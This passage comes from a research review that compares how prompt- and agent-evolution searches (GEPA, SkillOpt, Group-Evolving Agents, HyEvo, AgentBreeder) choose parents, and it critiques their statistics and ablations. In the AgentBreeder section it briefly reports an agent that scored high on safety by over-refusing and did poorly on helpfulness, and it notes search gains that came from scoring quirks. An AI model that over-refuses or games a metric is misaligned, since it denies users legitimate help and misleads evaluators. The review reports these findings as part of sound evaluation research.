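|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.33 | 58.33 | 57.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.90 | 30.44 | 36.39 | 38.61 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 45.33 | 41.00 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 85.45 | 81.08 | 91.85 |
| Average gain | – | +6.05 | +5.11 | +12.44 |

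GEPA came first on all four tasks, beating greedy selection by 4.0 to 8.2 points. In the example Agrawal and colleagues illustrate, greedy search made one successful revision and then spent the rest of its budget trying to improve on it. The invented greedy search stalled at Voter in a similar way.

Beam search did slightly worse than greedy selection on average, so allowing a few more high-scoring parents was not enough to improve on it. The experiment did not test drawing parents at random from the whole pool. On HotpotQA, where the scores appear to be 0 or 1 and the validation set is long, GEPA's rule may not differ much from random selection. The result therefore supports building on a wider range of prompts, but it is weaker evidence that the benefit comes from tracking the best prompt for each question.

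On IFBench, greedy selection finished 6.46 points below the starting prompts. The search returns the candidate with the best validation average, and the starting prompts are among the candidates. The returned prompts must therefore have done at least as well as the starting ones in validation but worse on the test, which uses kinds of instruction that are absent from the training and validation questions. A stall cannot explain that drop. GEPA gained only 1.71 points on IFBench.

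The paper reports one score for each selection rule and task, and doesn't report the spread across repeated searches. GEPA's lead over greedy selection on HotpotQA is 12 questions out of 300, or about one standard error. GEPA leads on all four tasks, which is more convincing than any single gap, but the comparison covers only one small model.

### One prompt for everything, or one for each task

Diversity helped the search in this experiment, but GEPA returns only the prompts with the best average. A specialist such as Units may be a useful parent, but the user never runs it. The results don't show whether several different agents would work well together. *BONSAI* (2026), a tree search over written instructions for agents, similarly uses more than the validation score to decide what to revise, but deploys the document that scores highest.

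Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended GEPA's search from prompts to code and whole agents in *optimize_anything*. With Gemini 3 Flash, the search turned a ten-line agent for ARC-AGI grid puzzles into a program of more than 300 lines, raising test accuracy from 32.5% to 89.5% for about $145. They did not run a greedy version, so it is unclear how much the Pareto front contributed to the gain.

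The system can also return the best candidate for each task in a known set, while all the tasks draw parents from a shared pool. When it wrote ten programs for graphics processors, 90% were at least as fast as the standard version when the tasks shared a pool, compared with 60% when the system worked on each program separately. In both cases, 40% were at least 10% faster than the standard version.

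Sharing made results worse on a geometry problem, packing circles into a square. The system scored 2.636 for 26 circles when it searched for that case alone, and 2.597 when it searched for eleven different numbers of circles together. The graphics programs could reuse one another's techniques, but a good arrangement of 26 circles is little help in arranging 27. A varied pool is more useful when solutions to one task contain parts that help with another.

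### Merging two lineages

GEPA can also combine prompts from different branches of the search. Suppose an agent has one prompt for writing search queries and another for summarising documents. If one branch has improved the first prompt and another has improved the second, a merge takes the improved version of each. The two candidates must share an ancestor and both score at least as well as that ancestor. GEPA could merge candidates up to five times per run.

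| Task | GPT-4.1 Mini, no merging | GPT-4.1 Mini, merging | Qwen3 8B, no merging | Qwen3 8B, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.00 | 65.67 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench | 52.72 | 55.95 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer | 51.67 | 56.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 94.47 | 96.46 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| Average | 66.97 | 68.69 | 61.28 | 57.62 |

Merging helped GPT-4.1 Mini on three of the four tasks and hurt Qwen3 8B on three. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the timing of the merges explains the difference, since they used the same settings for both models and merging makes sense only after the branches have learned different things.

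With Qwen3 8B on IFBench, the 10.4-point drop after adding merging is larger than GEPA's 8.2-point lead over greedy selection, although GEPA chose parents by the same rule with and without merging. Merging may have hurt performance, or IFBench results may vary a lot from one search to the next. If they do, the low greedy score could be partly bad luck.

### The same test with a newer model

Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, repeated the comparison on two of the same tasks. They ran four rules for choosing a parent in one program, giving each the same starting point and 100 rounds. The HotpotQA searches used GPT-5.6 Luna.

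| Parent rule | HotpotQA | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer only (greedy) | 64.00 | 65.92 |
| GEPA's rule | 64.33 | 69.18 |
| MAP-Elites | 66.67 | 69.52 |
| Coverage roster | 69.33 | 70.03 |

Greedy selection came last on both tasks, which agrees with the 2025 result. But GEPA's rule beat it by only 0.33 points on HotpotQA, or one question in 300, and by 3.26 points on IFBench.

The coverage roster gives credit for solving questions that other parents cannot. It adds candidates one at a time, each time taking the one that solves the most questions not yet covered. If a candidate adds m questions, its weight in the draw for a parent is

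mᵖ,

where p is a setting, equal to 2 in the table. In the invented example, Stepwise adds three questions and Units adds one, so their weights are 9 and 1. Short adds nothing and stays out.

The roster's first place is weak evidence because Yoo and colleagues ran each rule only once per task. When they tried different values of p on HotpotQA, the scores were 58.67 for p = 0.5, 66.00 for p = 1, 57.00 for p = 1.5 and 69.33 for p = 2. Much of this difference is probably variation between searches, since it is hard to see why 1.5 should do so much worse than both 1 and 2. The best and worst rules on HotpotQA differed by only 5.3 points, less than the 9-point drop from p = 1 to p = 1.5.

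### Accepting only strict improvements

*SkillOpt* (2026) is much closer to greedy search. It improves a single document of advice, called a skill, which the agent's model reads before each task. A language model analyses the agent's successes and failures and proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements. The edited skill replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher than the best so far on a separate set of questions. The finished skills contained just one to four accepted edits.

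Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA and SkillOpt with two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting both methods from minimal instructions in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. The table shows the change in test score, in points, on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500.

| Task and model | GEPA | SkillOpt |
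|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | −0.64 | −6.18 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.00 | −3.22 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | +5.60 | +0.40 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | +7.60 | +3.60 |

GEPA did better in all four cases, but on HotpotQA it never improved on the starting prompt. With Qwen, it returned that prompt unchanged. Both of GEPA's gains in mathematics and both of SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

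This doesn't show that GEPA's selection rule was responsible. The two methods edit text differently and had different budgets, and in mathematics GEPA used 100 validation questions where SkillOpt used 50. The history of GEPA's winning prompt for DeepSeek also shows no sign that diversity mattered. The starting prompt scored 85.9 in validation, its revision 86.8, and a revision of that one 91.9. Each parent was the highest scorer at the time, so greedy selection would have chosen both. GEPA kept another candidate on the front that scored 91.2, but the winning prompt did not descend from it.

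GEPA's prompt fixed 18 answers. In 12 of them, the original agent had given no readable final answer, and in the other 6 it had given an answer equivalent to the correct one in a format that the scorer rejected. As far as Giummarra and colleagues could tell, the gain did not come from better mathematics either.

SkillOpt's strict rule offers less protection than it seems to. If k candidates are no better than the starting point, the best of them will still appear to gain about

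(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the score differences across questions. For SkillOpt on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, this comes to 7.9 points. The search accepted an edit that gained only 0.8 points on the selection questions, and the finished skill then lost 6.2 points on the test. The edit encouraged fuller answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211", which the scorer penalised. With Qwen, a 15.6-point gain on the selection questions became a loss of 3.2 points on the test. GEPA is open to the same problem when it returns the candidate with the highest validation average.

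In an earlier run with Qwen, SkillOpt scored 86.4% in mathematics and GEPA scored 85.2%, the reverse of their order in the later run. Server failures affected about a tenth of the questions for both methods in the earlier run, so it is poor evidence that SkillOpt is better. Still, the two runs together do not establish a stable advantage for GEPA.

### How much repeated searches differ

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this variation directly with 1,030 searches. They tested seven methods, including GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a simpler relative of SkillOpt. The score from a single search, tested once, typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

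These figures give a rough way to judge the two comparisons of parent rules. If s is the standard deviation of one result, the average difference between two rules over t tasks has a standard deviation of

s × √(2 / t).

For the four tasks in the original experiment, the estimate is between 1.2 and 2.9 points. GEPA's average lead of 6.4 points over greedy selection is more than twice the larger figure, so it is unlikely to be pure luck. For the two tasks that Yoo and colleagues used, the estimate is between 1.7 and 4.1 points, so the average lead of 1.8 points could easily be luck. The estimate assumes that searches on these tasks vary about as much as those that Zeng and colleagues ran on other benchmarks. The large swing on IFBench suggests that searches with Qwen3 8B may vary more.

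Noise is a particular problem for a rule that tracks the best prompt on each question, because each record may rest on a single run, and one lucky run can put a prompt on the front. Zeng and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite eight times each on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and then retested every prompt and skill found along the way. The searches had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the retests showed changes of between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

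A separate test with 100 skills showed that better candidates did exist, since choosing the best skill for each task would have gained about 3.3 points more than luck alone could explain. But when the selection rules of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite used two trial runs of each skill, both picked the better of two skills only 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. A varied pool is of little use if the search can't identify its good candidates. Two runs are very little evidence, though, and a search with 300 validation questions can estimate a prompt's average much more reliably.

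Large gains are easier to detect, but they may not need a varied pool. Zeng and colleagues looked for the one instruction most responsible for each large gain and added it to the starting prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, that sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It usually worked because of a quirk in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When they corrected the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

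## Rewarding novelty directly: Group-Evolving Agents and grid archives

GEPA gives a prompt credit for every question on which it has the top score, even if many other prompts solve the same question. A search can instead measure how much each agent's behaviour differs from the others' and reward that difference directly, as Group-Evolving Agents does when it chooses parents. It scored 14.3 points higher than a reimplemented Darwin Gödel Machine on one coding benchmark and 20 points higher on another. But it also lets agents learn from one another's records, and no experiment shows how much of the gain came from rewarding novelty.

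HyEvo tested grid archives, which keep the best agent of each kind, more directly. Its grid beat greedy selection by 1.68 points, or about two questions.

### Accuracy times the square root of novelty

Weng and colleagues define an agent's novelty as its average cosine distance to the four agents with the most similar success vectors:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄) / 4,

where each d is one minus the cosine similarity. The search ranks every agent in the archive by

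parent score = accuracy × √novelty

and takes the top two as parents.

An agent with an accuracy of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04 has a parent score of 0.6 × √0.04 = 0.12. Another agent with an accuracy of 0.5 but a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.5 × √0.09 = 0.15, so it ranks higher. With these accuracies, the less accurate agent ranks higher whenever its novelty is more than 1.44 times the other's, because (0.6 / 0.5)² = 1.44.

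Cosine distance makes weak agents look novel, but multiplying it by accuracy limits this effect. In an archive of independent agents that each solve 60% of the tasks, a new agent that solves 30% would score about 0.23, while one that solves 60% would score about 0.38.

The rule compares each parent with the archive but not with the other parent. Two agents that solve exactly the same tasks have the same accuracy and novelty, so they tie. If they tie for first place, the search picks both, and the pair has no behavioural diversity.

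### Two parents, one pool of records

Each parent contributes four records to a shared pool:

- the changes made to its own code so far,
- its attempted solution to one randomly chosen task that it failed,
- the log of that attempt, including every tool call,
- the test result.

OpenAI's o1 reads the whole pool and writes instructions for improving each parent. Each parent then edits its own code, which gives two new agents per round. The archive keeps any new agent that runs and can do basic coding.

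Suppose one parent has a good tool for searching files and the other has learned to run tests before it submits an answer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent sees only its own records, so the two improvements stay in separate branches unless an agent in one branch rediscovers the other branch's improvement. In Group-Evolving Agents, both children can inherit both improvements.

### The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine

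Weng and colleagues ran their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine for twice as many rounds as Group-Evolving Agents, because it produces one new agent per round instead of two. Both methods therefore produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot. Both also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the same point in the search.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
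|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 38.2% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, reimplemented | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 71.0% | 88.3% |

A full search cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot with either method. The paper gives one result per method and benchmark.

The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. Most agents attempted up to 60 tasks, and only the best went on to all 500. Of those two totals, only 60 can give a score of 56.7% (34 solved), and only 500 can give 71.0% (355 solved). The third-best agents allow a fairer comparison because both of their scores are consistent with 60 tasks. Group-Evolving Agents' third-best agent solved 38 and the baseline's solved 29. The gap is still 15 points, with a standard error of about 9 points.

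The Polyglot result is better supported. Both scores are consistent with a 60-task test, with 53 tasks solved against 41, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. This 20-point gap is also far larger than the 2.3-point standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues found between repeat searches with the original Darwin Gödel Machine, though they used a different model.

### Novelty or sharing

The new system differs from its baseline in how it ranks parents, how many it uses at once, and which records they can read. Weng and colleagues report no ablation that separates these changes. They could have run one version that shared records between the two most accurate agents, and another that chose parents by novelty but kept their records separate.

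Their own analysis suggests that sharing mattered more. They identified nine changes to the agents' tools that drove most of the improvement. The best agent from Group-Evolving Agents had eight of them, and the baseline's best agent had five. The baseline had also discovered the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. A novelty reward alone would not solve this problem, because the baseline had already explored widely enough to find the useful changes but had failed to combine them.

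The best agent also drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the baseline's best. This is weaker evidence, because a method that uses two contributors per round tends to give an agent more ancestors whether or not the second contributor helps.

Ren and colleagues tested whether merging the changes from ELITE's seven children works better than picking one child, with no reward for novelty in either case. When a language model picked one child and the changes were not merged, the score fell by 2.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 5.3 points on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. They ran this alternative only once, but the result suggests that combining improvements is useful in itself. The Mendel Gödel Machine's large gain on Polyglot also supports this, because most of the gain disappeared without comparisons between branches.

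Sharing doesn't always help, however. *SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents that could read one another's histories with agents that learned alone, and gave each lone agent as many attempts as the whole group. Each of the five used a model from a different developer. On machine-learning research tasks, sharing gave no agent a confirmed advantage. In a trading game, it helped the agents using DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 but harmed the one using Kimi-K2.5, which had done best alone.

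The amount of shared material mattered too. In a test on the trading game, the five agents averaged 28.2 with no history, 38.6 with everyone's full history, and 55.4 with only the record of the previous round's winner. Individual agents' results varied widely, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, reading everything was not clearly best, and Group-Evolving Agents may benefit from limiting the pool to two parents.

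Some evidence supports the other half of the method, which sometimes prefers a weaker parent. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that in each of four pools of four parents, the parent with the highest test score was not the one whose offspring improved most. But if score and improvement were unrelated, this would happen in all four pools about 32% of the time, since three of the four parents in each pool are lower-ranked. A weak parent's offspring also have more room to improve, and can improve a lot while remaining worse than a strong parent's. The comparison also doesn't show that *unusual* parents are better than other weak parents.

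### Repairing a broken agent

Weng and colleagues also describe their system as more robust, based on how quickly it repairs faults in an agent's code. They picked an agent from the archive at random and manually inserted errors into its code. They paired it with a working agent from its original parent group and counted how many rounds it took to remove the errors. For comparison, a faulty agent repaired itself using only its own records.

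| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a sound partner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Alone | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 |

The speed-up is clear even with only five trials, since the slowest repair with a partner was twice as fast as the fastest one without. But the partner's records show the faulty agent what a working program does, so an intact copy of the same agent, which would add no novelty, might have helped just as much.

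The test also provides little evidence about groups in which every agent has the same fault. If both parents had inherited a broken file editor from a common ancestor, neither could show the other how to fix it. The test measures recovery during the search, so it does not show that the finished agents answer questions more reliably.

### HyEvo's grid against greedy selection

Xu and colleagues' system, HyEvo, keeps the best agent for each combination of step count and share of steps that are model calls. Accuracy makes up 90% of an agent's score, and low cost and speed make up the rest.

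HyEvo draws a parent from the grid half the time and otherwise draws one at random from earlier agents, including those that have lost their place in the grid. The meta-agent reads a log of the parent's errors and diagnoses its failures before it writes a new agent.

With GPT-4o mini answering the questions, HyEvo averaged 84.8% over five mathematics and programming benchmarks. AFlow and MaAS, two earlier systems that assemble agents from ready-made parts, averaged 82.3% and 83.6%. On a set of short programming problems, HyEvo's agent took 2.4 seconds per question, compared with 23.9 for AFlow's, and cost about a thirteenth as much. These savings come mainly from replacing model calls with code, so they are not evidence that the grid helps.

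Xu and colleagues tested the grid more directly in an ablation, running three versions for 40 rounds on competition mathematics with DeepSeek-V3. Each version's score is consistent with a whole number of correct answers out of 119 questions.

| Version | Validation accuracy | Questions solved, if there were 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.67% | 96 |
| Greedy selection instead of the grid | 78.99% | 94 |
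| Grid, but no diagnosis of failures | 76.47% | 91 |

The grid raised the score by two questions, and the diagnosis step raised it by five. Xu and colleagues found that the system with the grid scored higher on the test questions too. However, the full system also shows the meta-agent an agent from a different cell, so removing the grid removed a source of ideas as well as a way of choosing parents.

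A lead this small could easily be luck, but MAP-Elites also beat greedy selection in the earlier comparison of prompts by Yoo and colleagues, by 2.7 and 3.6 points. If there were no real difference, MAP-Elites would still win all three comparisons one time in eight. The three results make a modest benefit plausible but do not establish it.

HyEvo assigns agents to cells by structure, not behaviour, so even an agent that solves questions no other agent can solve loses its place to a higher scorer in the same cell. A grid based on success vectors might protect more useful differences or mostly preserve lucky results.

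### Keeping populations apart

HyEvo also divides its agents between two islands, which are separate populations that evolve on their own and occasionally receive copies of the best agents from elsewhere. This separation lets a weak but promising design improve before it competes with the strongest agents. For example, Coder, the invented agent whose programs often crash, could survive on an island that had not yet received a copy of Voter.

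Each round of HyEvo works on one island, and every 15 rounds the islands exchange their top agents. In one search, the first island had developed code that checked the format of answers, and the second an agent that analysed a problem before solving it. After that agent moved to the first island, the meta-agent combined the two ideas into the best workflow of the search.

This is a good example of how islands are meant to work, but there was no single-island version for comparison. Each island received only about 20 new agents over 40 rounds, and the islands exchanged agents twice. Splitting such a small budget could also slow the search.

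Island methods isolate groups of agents on purpose, whereas Weng and colleagues blame isolation for the baseline's failure to combine its discoveries. These views are compatible if agents need time apart to develop different ideas and later contact to combine them. Neither paper varied how often agents shared what they had learned, so neither shows how much separation is useful.

A search that uses both islands and a grid can still be very unreliable. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) used both to write programs that decide what a simulated robot or game player observes and what earns it a reward. In five runs of the same search on the hardest task, two found programs that led to success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. If agent searches vary even a fraction as much, HyEvo's two-question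 gap is hard to interpret without repeat runs.

### Using different models to write the candidates

Another way to get variety is to have different language models write the candidates. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tried this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to disable one another inside a simulated computer. They evolved the programs with MAP-Elites and kept the total number of model calls about equal across setups. The mixed setup used two Claude models and two GPT models, one for each of four connected searches.

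The last column below gives the share of human-written opponents that the best evolved program beat or tied, averaged over the four models.

| Setup | Share of cells filled | Beat or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one model | 63.0% | 71% |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 70% |
| Four searches, four models | 80.6% | 77% |

Running four searches with the same model did not fill more of the grid than running one, so the extra breadth probably came from mixing models. The paper's QD-score results are less reliable, because the mixed setup is well ahead in a table but the same-model setup is first in the caption of a graph.

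The improvement in quality may have come from stronger partners rather than different ones, since the searches exchanged their best programs at the end of each round. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four in the same-model setup, gained most from the mixture, rising from 54% to 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, rose only from 82.5% to 85%. Pairing Haiku with several copies of Sonnet would have helped separate the two explanations.

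The experiment also evolved game programs rather than LLM agents, and every setup used MAP-Elites. It therefore supports mixing models within a quality-diversity search but does not show that such a search beats a greedy one.

### AgentBreeder and cells without fixed borders

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) needs no grid chosen in advance. It converts each agent's name and code into an embedding of 12 numbers and groups agents whose embeddings are close. It recalculates the groups in every generation and draws parents from the best agents in each group.

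The distance threshold above which two agents count as different controls how selective the search is. If it is too low, nearly every agent forms its own group and becomes a possible parent, however poor its score. If it is too high, most agents fall into one group and the search becomes almost greedy. Rosser and Foerster chose a threshold of 0.7 as a compromise, but did not report results for other values.

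They ran the search to optimise only accuracy, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent and GPT-4o mini answering the questions. They then tested the resulting agents alongside the best agents Hu and colleagues had published. The table gives scores on 500 test questions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Best hand-written agent | Agent from Hu and colleagues | AgentBreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
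| Reading (DROP) | 70.4 ± 3.1 | 72.0 ± 3.0 | 72.3 ± 3.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.6 ± 3.4 | 80.4 ± 3.4 | 82.4 ± 3.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 39.4 ± 4.4 | 37.4 ± 3.6 | 41.2 ± 4.4 |

AgentBreeder scored slightly higher than the earlier agents on all three benchmarks, but the intervals overlap, and it did not clearly beat the best hand-written agents either. The comparison also favours AgentBreeder, which designed its agents for GPT-4o mini and tested 200 new agents per search. Hu and colleagues had designed theirs for GPT-3.5 and tested 30. Even with these advantages, dividing the archive into groups produced little measurable gain in accuracy.

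The groups may be more useful when a search has several goals. In another mode, AgentBreeder kept the agents in each group with the best trade-offs between accuracy and resistance to harmful requests. In the general-knowledge search, one agent scored 84.4% on safety with 84.0% accuracy, while no hand-written agent scored above 40.8% on safety. However, one agent from the science search reached 95.2% on safety partly by refusing too much, and it scored only 49.6% on a helpfulness test. A more varied set of agents gives a user more trade-offs to choose from but can also include agents that exploit a flaw in the scoring.

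### Accuracy and diversity have not been tested together

None of these studies compares a quality-diversity archive of LLM agents with greedy search on both final accuracy and final behavioural diversity.

| Study | Compared with greedy search | Diversity of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | No | Not measured |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, on accuracy | No comparison |
| Rosser and Foerster | No | Not measured |
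| Donaghy and Rastogi (game programs) | No | Share of cells filled |

El and colleagues did measure both accuracy and diversity, but they tested neither greedy search nor a quality-diversity archive.

A related experiment outside agent design shows how such a comparison could control for quality. *EliteReplay* (2026) used MAP-Elites to collect correct solutions for training a language model, and compared them with correct solutions from independent sampling. Both methods made 72,000 attempts. Pairs of solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time with MAP-Elites and 45.5% of the time with independent sampling. Since every solution was correct, lower accuracy cannot explain the greater variety. However, the comparison measured differences in the structure of the code and did not include greedy search.

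The search in Group-Evolving Agents rewarded novelty, but its three best SWE-bench agents were closely related. They had the same first three improvements, which accounted for 42 of the 50 to 60 points of gains listed for each agent, and the top two also shared a fourth. The three agents may still fail on different tasks, but Weng and colleagues do not report how much their failures overlap. Sharing records could have made the agents more alike, since it spreads each useful change through the population.

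## Changing how varied a research agent's ideas are

The experiments so far changed the rule for choosing earlier agents, and some then measured how varied the new agents were. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) instead directly changed how varied a single agent's ideas were on one task, not how much agents differed from each other. Its results are evidence about whether variety helps a search, but not about whether a search produces a diverse set of agents or whether deploying several helps.

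A research agent told to propose similar ideas won medals in about 39% of its attempts at machine-learning competitions, compared with about 46% normally. Around half of that drop came from two competitions in which the agent kept trying a model it could not get to work. Variety seems to have protected the agent from repeating a failure, but the evidence that it also led to better solutions is much weaker.

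### Counting the models an agent plans to train

The agents worked on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. In each one, the agent gets a dataset and must train a machine-learning model to predict things such as which comments are toxic. The agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

Each research agent is a search program that drafts up to five initial solutions, repairs those that crash, and improves the promising ones until its 24 hours run out. Most of the experiments used two agents from *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025). One chooses greedily which solution to improve, and the other uses Monte Carlo tree search, which also selects less explored solutions.

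Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded what kind of model each initial draft planned to train, such as a neural network for images or a set of decision trees. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of these choices:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that use model type i. Five drafts of the same type have an entropy of 0. A three-to-two split between two types gives 0.97, and five different types give 2.32.

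The reported values range from about 2.5 to 4.5, which is more than five drafts can produce, so each value must cover drafts from many competitions. An agent that always used one type of model for images and another for tables would look varied, even if its five drafts for each competition were identical. A second measure, the average number of different types among the drafts for one competition, avoids this problem.

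### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Across 11,000 attempts with six language models, entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the medal rate, 0.66 with the agent's percentile among human entrants, and 0.72 with a normalised score on which 0 is the worst human result and 1 the best. The number of types per competition also rose with the medal rate.

Much of this could reflect the quality of the language models. The three that won the most medals (o3 and two versions of gpt-oss) averaged 3.5 types in their first five drafts, and the other three averaged 2.8. A better language model may both know more techniques and write better code, so variety and medals could rise together without one causing the other.

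The p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ assumes that every run is independent. But the runs came from only twelve combinations of language model and search program, and with twelve independent points the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.05. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas, cites the study as showing that diversity "predicts" performance. That is fair as long as "predicts" isn't taken to mean "causes".

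The search program also affected variety. With o3, an older greedy agent, AIDE, planned one of just two model types in 70% of its drafts. In the greedy agent of Toledo and colleagues, the four most common types made up 68% of drafts. A greedy agent can therefore produce varied ideas, because it writes its first drafts before there is anything to select.

### Asking for similar ideas

To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran both of the newer agents with DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the competitions, ten times each. The normal prompt encourages variety in three ways:

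- It describes the agent's earlier drafts.
- It asks for a different approach each time.
- It asks for a simple first draft, then two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones.

The low-diversity prompt dropped the second and third features and used the descriptions of earlier drafts to ask for *similar* ideas. As intended, the agent's ideas became less varied, and the share of competitions in which it tried at most two model types rose from 40% to 70%.

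| Result | Greedy, normal | Greedy, similar ideas | Tree search, normal | Tree search, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medal rate | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Valid submissions | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Normalised score | 89% | 83% | 91% | 82% |
| Percentile among humans | 64 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Elo rating | 1004 | 998 | 1017 | 982 |

The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points for the greedy agent and 8.4 for tree search. With 220 attempts per version, the standard error of each difference is at most about 4.7 points, so the two drops together are fairly convincing. Changing what the agent was told to try had a larger effect here than changing how it chose which solution to improve, since the two search rules differed by only 1.5 points with the normal prompt.

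The Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons of scores, changed less. The gaps correspond to the normal version beating the low-diversity version in about 51% of comparisons for the greedy agent and 55% for tree search, so the low-diversity version did nearly as well on a typical competition.

### Where the medals went

Two competitions, both about converting written text to its spoken form, account for most of the fall in valid submissions. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use the language model T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 as well, but they had other drafts to use instead. Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that these two competitions account for around half of the lost medals.

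The other measures fit this explanation. If a failed attempt counts as zero, dividing the average percentile by the share of valid submissions gives the average percentile of the valid submissions alone. This is 65.3 with the normal prompt and 65.2 with the low-diversity prompt for the greedy agent, and 66.3 and 66.7 for tree search. Among valid submissions, asking for similar ideas barely affected the average rank, although they still won somewhat fewer medals.

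Variety helps in such cases because it makes the agent less likely to end up with no working model. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being unable to implement any given type of model. If all five drafts use the same type, the agent has a 10% chance of ending up with no working model. If the drafts include two types that fail independently, the chance is 1%. The second type helps even if it is no better than the first, as long as the agent can make it work.

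### Other effects of the prompt

The new prompt also removed the request for drafts of increasing complexity, which could itself have affected performance. A simple first draft is likely to run and gives the agent something to submit, while a more advanced one may be needed to win a medal. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found elsewhere in their data that agents won more medals when they spent longer on each working solution, which they take as a sign that more complex solutions do better. Some of the lost medals may therefore be due to the missing complexity instructions rather than the lack of variety.

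The experiment also compared encouraging variety with discouraging it. An agent told to imitate its earlier drafts may stick with a failing approach it would otherwise have abandoned, so the drop in medals shows the harm of forced repetition more clearly than the benefit of adding variety to an ordinary agent.

A second test, which avoided some of these problems, varied the temperature, a setting that makes a language model's word choices more or less random. Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed all three features that encourage variety from the greedy agent and ran it at temperatures above and below the recommended 0.6. The medal rate, valid submissions, normalised score and percentile did not change, and only the Elo rating improved significantly at higher temperatures. They suspect that temperature also affects the quality of the code, which could hide a benefit from more varied ideas.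 They don't report whether temperature changed the mix of model types, so the test may not have varied the ideas.

They acknowledge that changing a prompt can have side effects and suggest using one language model to propose ideas and another to write the code. Keeping the complexity instructions and changing only the request for similar or different ideas would also help.

### Wider exploration on research problems

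Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, looked for the same relationship on eight research problems, such as learning from few examples or protecting the privacy of training data. Each agent starts from existing research code and tries to improve it in up to 100 steps. The diversity of a run is the average distance of its code embeddings from their mean:

D = (1/n) Σ |eₜ − ē|,

where eₜ is the embedding of the code after step t, n is the number of steps with valid code, and ē is the mean embedding.

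The AI Scientist explores many ideas in parallel, AIDE (here a commercial version) searches a tree of solutions, and Claude Code had instructions to refine one line of work. The last column of the table below shows the number of problems on which each system scored best, including one tie.

| System | Diversity | Steps completed | Best scores, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, GPT-5 | 28.5 | 100% | 1 |
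| AI Scientist, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9 | 100% | 4 |
| AIDE, GPT-5 | 28.6 | 54% | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.4 | 69% | 2 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | 8.8 | 7% | 1 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that, with the language model fixed, the agent that explores more widely tends to do better. This conclusion rests mainly on the two Gemini systems, where The AI Scientist was slightly more diverse and beat AIDE on five of the eight problems. On two of those five, AIDE never improved on the starting code, possibly because it could edit only one file. A third was the privacy problem, where the score measures how well an attacker can tell which examples a model was trained on, and 0.5 means guessing. The AI Scientist's winning score of 0.175 is questionable because an attacker could reverse the guesses and reach 0.825, which is worse than the starting code's 0.811. With GPT-5, the two agents were equally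 diverse and AIDE won five problems to three.

The AI Scientist and AIDE both explored more widely with GPT-5 than with Gemini but had more best scores with Gemini, so diversity did not determine which model scored better for a given agent.

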